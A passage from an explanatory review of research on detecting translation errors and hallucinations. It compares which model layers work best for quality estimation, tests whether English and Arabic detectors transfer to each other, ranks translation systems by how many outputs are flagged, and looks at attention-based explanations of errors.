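Sindhujan and colleagues conclude that intermediate layers, especially the seventh from the end, are better than the last layer. This depends heavily on Aya, whose last layer did extremely badly. For the three Llama models, the last layer averaged 0.563, slightly higher than the 0.555 for the seventh from the end. The drop in the earliest layers tested is more consistent. Llama 2's sudden dip at the 11th layer suggests that some of the variation comes from unstable training.

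The practical lesson is to test several layers on labelled examples from the model in question. Fine-tuning mattered far more than the choice of layer, since the same models had average correlations of only 0.07 to 0.25 when prompted for a score without fine-tuning. Even the best combination of model and layer for each language pair did not always match CometKiwi, a metric trained on much more data. For Sinhala–English, the best combination had a correlation of 0.573, compared with 0.703 for CometKiwi. Because the researchers fine-tuned these models to judge translations, the results don't show where a translation system encodes its own uncertainty.

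### Does a detector work in another language?

Labelled errors are scarce in most languages, so it would help if a detector trained in one language worked in others. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, July 2026) tested this on question answering in English and Arabic. A hallucination in that task is a false answer, so the results apply to translation only indirectly.

Six language models answered the questions, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was true. The researchers measured how much each model's activations and attention changed from layer to layer, and how confident the model was in each token. They trained a small network on these measurements to detect false answers. The table shows the area under the curve.

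| Model | English only | Arabic only | Trained on English, tested on Arabic | Trained on Arabic, tested on English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.673 | 0.776 | 0.780 | 0.660 |
| Aya-23 | 0.829 | 0.760 | 0.734 | 0.573 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.698 | 0.706 | 0.667 | 0.597 |
| Ministral | 0.715 | 0.794 | 0.634 | 0.664 |
| ALLaM | 0.699 | 0.647 | 0.507 | 0.573 |
| SILMA | 0.700 | 0.789 | 0.433 | 0.439 |

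For Phi-4-mini, changing the language made almost no difference. For SILMA, a model adapted for Arabic, the transferred detector did worse than guessing, although detectors trained within each language worked reasonably well. The test sets had only about 200 questions, so small differences between models may be due to chance, but this one is large. Arabic answers had systematically lower token probabilities, so the researchers also had to rescale the measurements separately for each language.

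A change of subject caused similar problems. The researchers trained detectors on Arabic translations of the English questions and tested them on HalluScore, a collection of questions written for Arabic. Aya's detector scored 0.865, better than the 0.798 it scored when trained on HalluScore. When trained on HalluScore and tested on the translated questions, ALLaM's detector scored 0.444, again worse than guessing. If a vendor had tuned its detector on English–French news, the hospital would need to test it on German medical notes before relying on it.

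### Ranking systems

A detector that is too imprecise to judge single sentences could still help compare systems, because many of its mistakes might cancel out. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke ran eight Sinhala–English systems on the same 1,485 sentences. Their detector flagged the fewest translations, 51, for the smaller of two NLLB models and the most, 433, for OPUS-MT. Ranking the systems by average log-probability per word gives nearly the same order (Spearman correlation of about 0.88).

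This agreement is encouraging but proves little, because nobody checked the translations by hand. A system that paraphrases more freely would have more translations flagged and lower probabilities, even if its translations were just as good. For one M2M-100 system, LaBSE marked only 36 of the 129 flagged translations as suspicious.

Probabilities from different systems are also hard to compare, since one system may simply be more confident than another. The researchers avoided this problem by flagging the least confident 30% of sentences from each system, but that gives every system about the same number of flags. The hospital would be much safer choosing between systems based on human ratings of a few hundred translations from each.

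### Explaining an error

An explanation of a translation error could show where the error is or why the system made it. Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras (2021) offer evidence for the first kind in *Translation Error Detection as Rationale Extraction*. They took a model trained to rate whole translations and measured which words most affected its rating. If the model gives a translation a low score because of a wrong word, that word should be one of those that affected the score most.

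The rating model's attention was moderately good at finding words that editors had changed. The area under the curve was 0.79 for Romanian–English, 0.65 for Estonian–English and 0.69 for Nepali–English, compared with 0.88, 0.84 and 0.82 for a model trained on labelled words. The method can therefore help reviewers decide which words to check when no word labels exist.

Fomicheva and colleagues distinguish a plausible explanation, which matches what people would point to, from a faithful one, which identifies what the model relied on. Their test measures plausibility. The test also applies to the rating model, which may give "to 20 mg" a low score for reasons unrelated to why the translation system produced it.

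Source contribution comes closer to explaining the translation system's behaviour. A low value for "20" would suggest that the number came mainly from the English the system had already written. But Dale and colleagues tested only the average over each translation, so their results do not show that the value for a single word is reliable. The auditor could check this explanation by replacing "Dosis" ("dose") with "Temperatur" in the German sentence. If the system still wrote "20 mg", the word "Dosis" could not have been the cause.
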